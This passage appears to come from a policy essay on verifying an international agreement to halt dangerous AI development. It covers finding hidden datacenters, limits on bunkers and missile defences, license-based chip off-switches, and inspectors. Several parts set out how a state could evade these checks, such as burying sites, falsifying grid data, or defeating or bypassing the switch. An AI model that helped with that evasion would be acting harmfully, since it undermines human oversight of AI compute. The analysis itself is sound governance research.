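*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed plan for declaring sites. Its draft agreement would require governments to keep every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. They would register these clusters within 120 days and update the register at least every 90 days. The threshold is very low because the agreement is meant to halt dangerous AI development altogether. An agreement that only kept the largest projects exposed could ignore a few hundred hidden chips.

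That makes verification much more realistic. Satellites can reliably find datacenters above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). Ten thousand H100s is about 1% of the computing capacity at Colossus 2. An image classifier cited in the paper recognized every datacenter in its sample above the 10-megawatt threshold and missed all four below it.

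A determined state could hide more. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The upper figure is about what the world's largest site had in September 2024. They estimate that on the order of a million AI chips worldwide have no known owner. Hiding them all at one site would be extremely difficult, but multi-site training would allow a state to spread them across several.

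Electricity records could reveal some of these smaller sites. According to Parshall's *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026), sixteen H100s with cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. Utilities already find smaller hidden loads, such as cannabis farms and cryptocurrency mines. Chips that share a meter with a factory are harder to spot. To train a very large model within two years, a secret project would need about 20,000 H100s in one place, drawing 32 megawatts. Parshall counts about fifty American industrial sites that use enough power to hide that load, few enough for inspectors to visit them all.

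These results apply best to a government looking for private cheats in its own country. If the Chinese or US government were hiding a datacenter, it could also falsify the grid data it gave the other. Parshall also leaves out sites that generate their own power, which American developers are building in growing numbers.

Heat is less useful for detecting a site beside deep water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) finds that satellites are unlikely to detect the warmth of an underwater datacenter except in shallow, calm water. The same may be true of a mountain site that releases its heat into a fjord. The paper still considers underwater training less likely than training in underground or disguised sites, because large clusters need constant repairs. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected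 interruptions in 54 days, and technicians can't easily reach a sealed capsule on the seabed.

### Why governments might refuse

The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted protection from third parties, and states already strongly want the same protection for their datacenters. After the attacks of 2026, a government would struggle to explain to voters or investors why it had promised to leave its most expensive buildings undefended.

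States could agree to leave their datacenters exposed to strong attackers while still defending them against weak ones. The agreement could allow netting, concrete walls, guns, jammers and interceptor drones but forbid deep burial. It could also allow a few missile interceptors, because a numerical cap, like the ABM Treaty's limit of 100, can let a site stop a small attack but not a large one. Suppose a site has 20 interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a missile. If a regional enemy fires four missiles, the defenders can use five interceptors on each and will stop all four about 88% of the time. If a major power fires 50, about 40 will get through.

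This compromise would still deprive a major rival of the option of a deniable drone attack. It might not satisfy the Gulf states either, because Iran can fire many more than four ballistic missiles at them.

Governments could also ask to bury the computing they need to survive a war, which might take only 40 megawatts. But 25 bunkers of that size add up to a gigawatt, so the agreement would need to limit each country's total buried capacity as well as the capacity of each site. Both limits would have to cover datacenters abroad. The ABM Treaty banned missile defenses on foreign soil for a similar reason.

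China's gain is less clear, since it has much less AI computing and is less able to strike distant targets. Even if the United States promised to keep New Carlisle above ground, China could hardly hit it, while American bombers could still reach Chinese datacenters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other, so their promises in the ABM Treaty were worth about the same.

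China might agree if it received something else in return. The superpowers paired the ABM Treaty with an interim agreement on offensive missiles. Barnett and Scher list benefit sharing as one of several things that might help rivals move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. For example, the United States could offer China access to chips or the best American models, though many in Washington would oppose this.

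Private ownership of the datacenters is a smaller obstacle, because governments already make private firms comply with arms control. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a law in 1998 applying the treaty's rules to the chemical industry. Scher and colleagues' proposal would let companies keep their chips and use them remotely. Most developers already build above ground, so a ban on bunkers would cost them little.

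States would probably object more to inspectors, who might leak their secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could examine a site's code and report only whether the site complies, but they call the idea speculative. Both governments would also have to trust the inspecting AI.

### Stopping a datacenter without bombing it

Much of this difficulty comes from relying on bombs. Remote shutdown would give each country an agreed way to halt computing in the other's datacenters without damaging them. A site could then be protected from missiles, terrorists and third countries while its main rival could still shut it down. The shorter reach of China's missiles would also matter less. Hendrycks and colleagues mention "joint off-switches" as one way to make MAIM more stable, but do not describe how the switches would work between rival powers.

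*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a chip that would contain thousands of tiny security circuits, each doing a small task the chip needs, such as addition. When the chip powers on, each circuit has a usage allowance of zero. It generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority, which signs the number with a secret key and returns it as a license. The circuit checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which runs down as the chip works. When the allowance reaches zero, the circuit stops doing its task. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about 0.5% of an H100.

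If every chip needed signatures from both the US and Chinese governments to keep running, either government could stop the chips by not signing. Neither would have to send an "off" signal, which an owner could block by shielding or disconnecting the chips.

A switch would also let a rival wait for better evidence before confronting the owner. A rival has a reason to attack a half-built bunker because bombs will be less effective later, but the switch would work just as well after the bunker was finished. If the rival withheld licenses and the cooling plant kept running, that would be strong evidence that the owner had broken the agreement.

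### What would enforce the switch?

An owner that wanted to escape these controls could try to disable the security circuits, steal the signing key, or secretly stockpile chips made without the circuits. If its datacenter were deep underground, the rival would then have no good way to stop it.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the owner has a 30% chance of defeating the switch. If the owner succeeds, the rival bombs the site and has an 80% chance of stopping a surface datacenter, or a 20% chance of stopping a buried one.

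| | Chance of stopping the project by bombing alone | With a switch as well |
|---|---|---|
| Surface datacenter | 80% | 94% |
| Buried datacenter | 20% | 76% |

In the first example, the project was worth ten times its cost, so rivals needed better than a 90% chance of stopping it to make it a bad bet. Only the surface datacenter with a switch meets that standard. A buried one would meet it if the owner's chance of defeating the switch were below 12.5%. Remote shutdown can therefore replace physical exposure only if it is very hard to defeat. Otherwise, rivals need the datacenter to stay exposed so that they can enforce the shutdown.

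Scher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own agreement. They want chips in declared facilities partly because the chips are easier to disable there if a country persists in breaking the rules. They do not require the facilities to be far from cities, because they expect governments could usually shut the facilities down without much harm to anyone nearby.

However, exposure enforces the switch only if the rival is willing to bomb the datacenter. If there were a one-in-four chance that it would attack, the figure for the surface datacenter with a switch would fall from 94% to 76%. The RAND group's doubts about the credibility of missile strikes apply here too.

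### False alarms, hackers and wars

A government might use a switch too readily because it is much safer than a missile. Suppose using the switch brings the government a loss of only 10 and stops a project 90% of the time. Suppose also that the project has a 50% chance of being threatening, and that stopping a threatening project averts a loss of 100. Using the switch on suspicion is then worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 − 10, or 35. Waiting for confirmation is worth 40 if it is sure to come in time, but less than 35 if the chance of that is below 87.5%. In that case the government would do better to act on suspicion, and it would stop many harmless projects.

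Those mistakes would at least be reversible. Epoch AI puts the hardware at $30 billion per gigawatt, so if the chips last five years, an idle gigawatt wastes about $16 million a day. An agreement could discourage false alarms by making the country that withheld licenses pay for the losses they cause.

Accidents could also stop the chips. If someone cut the cables that carried the licenses, every chip would halt once its allowance ran out. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Longer licenses would protect better against accidents but would give an owner more time to finish a dangerous training run after its rival objected.

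Hackers could steal the signing keys and keep chips running without permission, or destroy every copy of the keys so that the chips never ran again. A rule that accepted signatures from any two of three authorities would partly protect against both, but no rival could then stop the chips on its own. Each government would do better to keep its veto and store several backups of its own key.

The greatest danger is that a country would withhold licenses at the start of a war. If the chips ran hospitals, banks or cyber defenses, the switch would be a weapon that strongly favored whoever used it first. Negotiators could exempt those chips or restrict the switch to training. Hendrycks and colleagues describe chips that would need permission to switch from serving users to training, or to connect to a larger cluster. But chips with built-in limits on networking do not exist yet, according to *Hardware-Level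 Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The paper describes the main objection to remote disablement as political, since many states would refuse to give anyone that much leverage over them.

### How close is the technology?

Petrie's switch is a design on paper for future chips, intended mainly to stop a private group with about $1 billion from secretly unlocking 10,000 or more chips. Mutual shutdown would require the switch to meet a more ambitious goal, resisting a government that openly attacks chips it owns. That government might also have designed the chips, so China would have to check American chips for hidden flaws and the United States would have to check Huawei's, probably by taking samples apart and examining their circuits.

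In late 2025, Scher and colleagues thought controls that could resist covert tampering by a capable state were two to five years away. Governments would then have to replace the chips already in use, or spend another year or two retrofitting them.

Until then, inspectors could stay at each site and cut the power if the agreement broke down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down AI systems as fairly straightforward if they are confined to datacenters. It is much harder if the owner's soldiers control the building. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors in December 2002 and tested a bomb less than four years later. If a country expelled inspectors from a buried datacenter, its rival would still face the problem the agreement was meant to solve.
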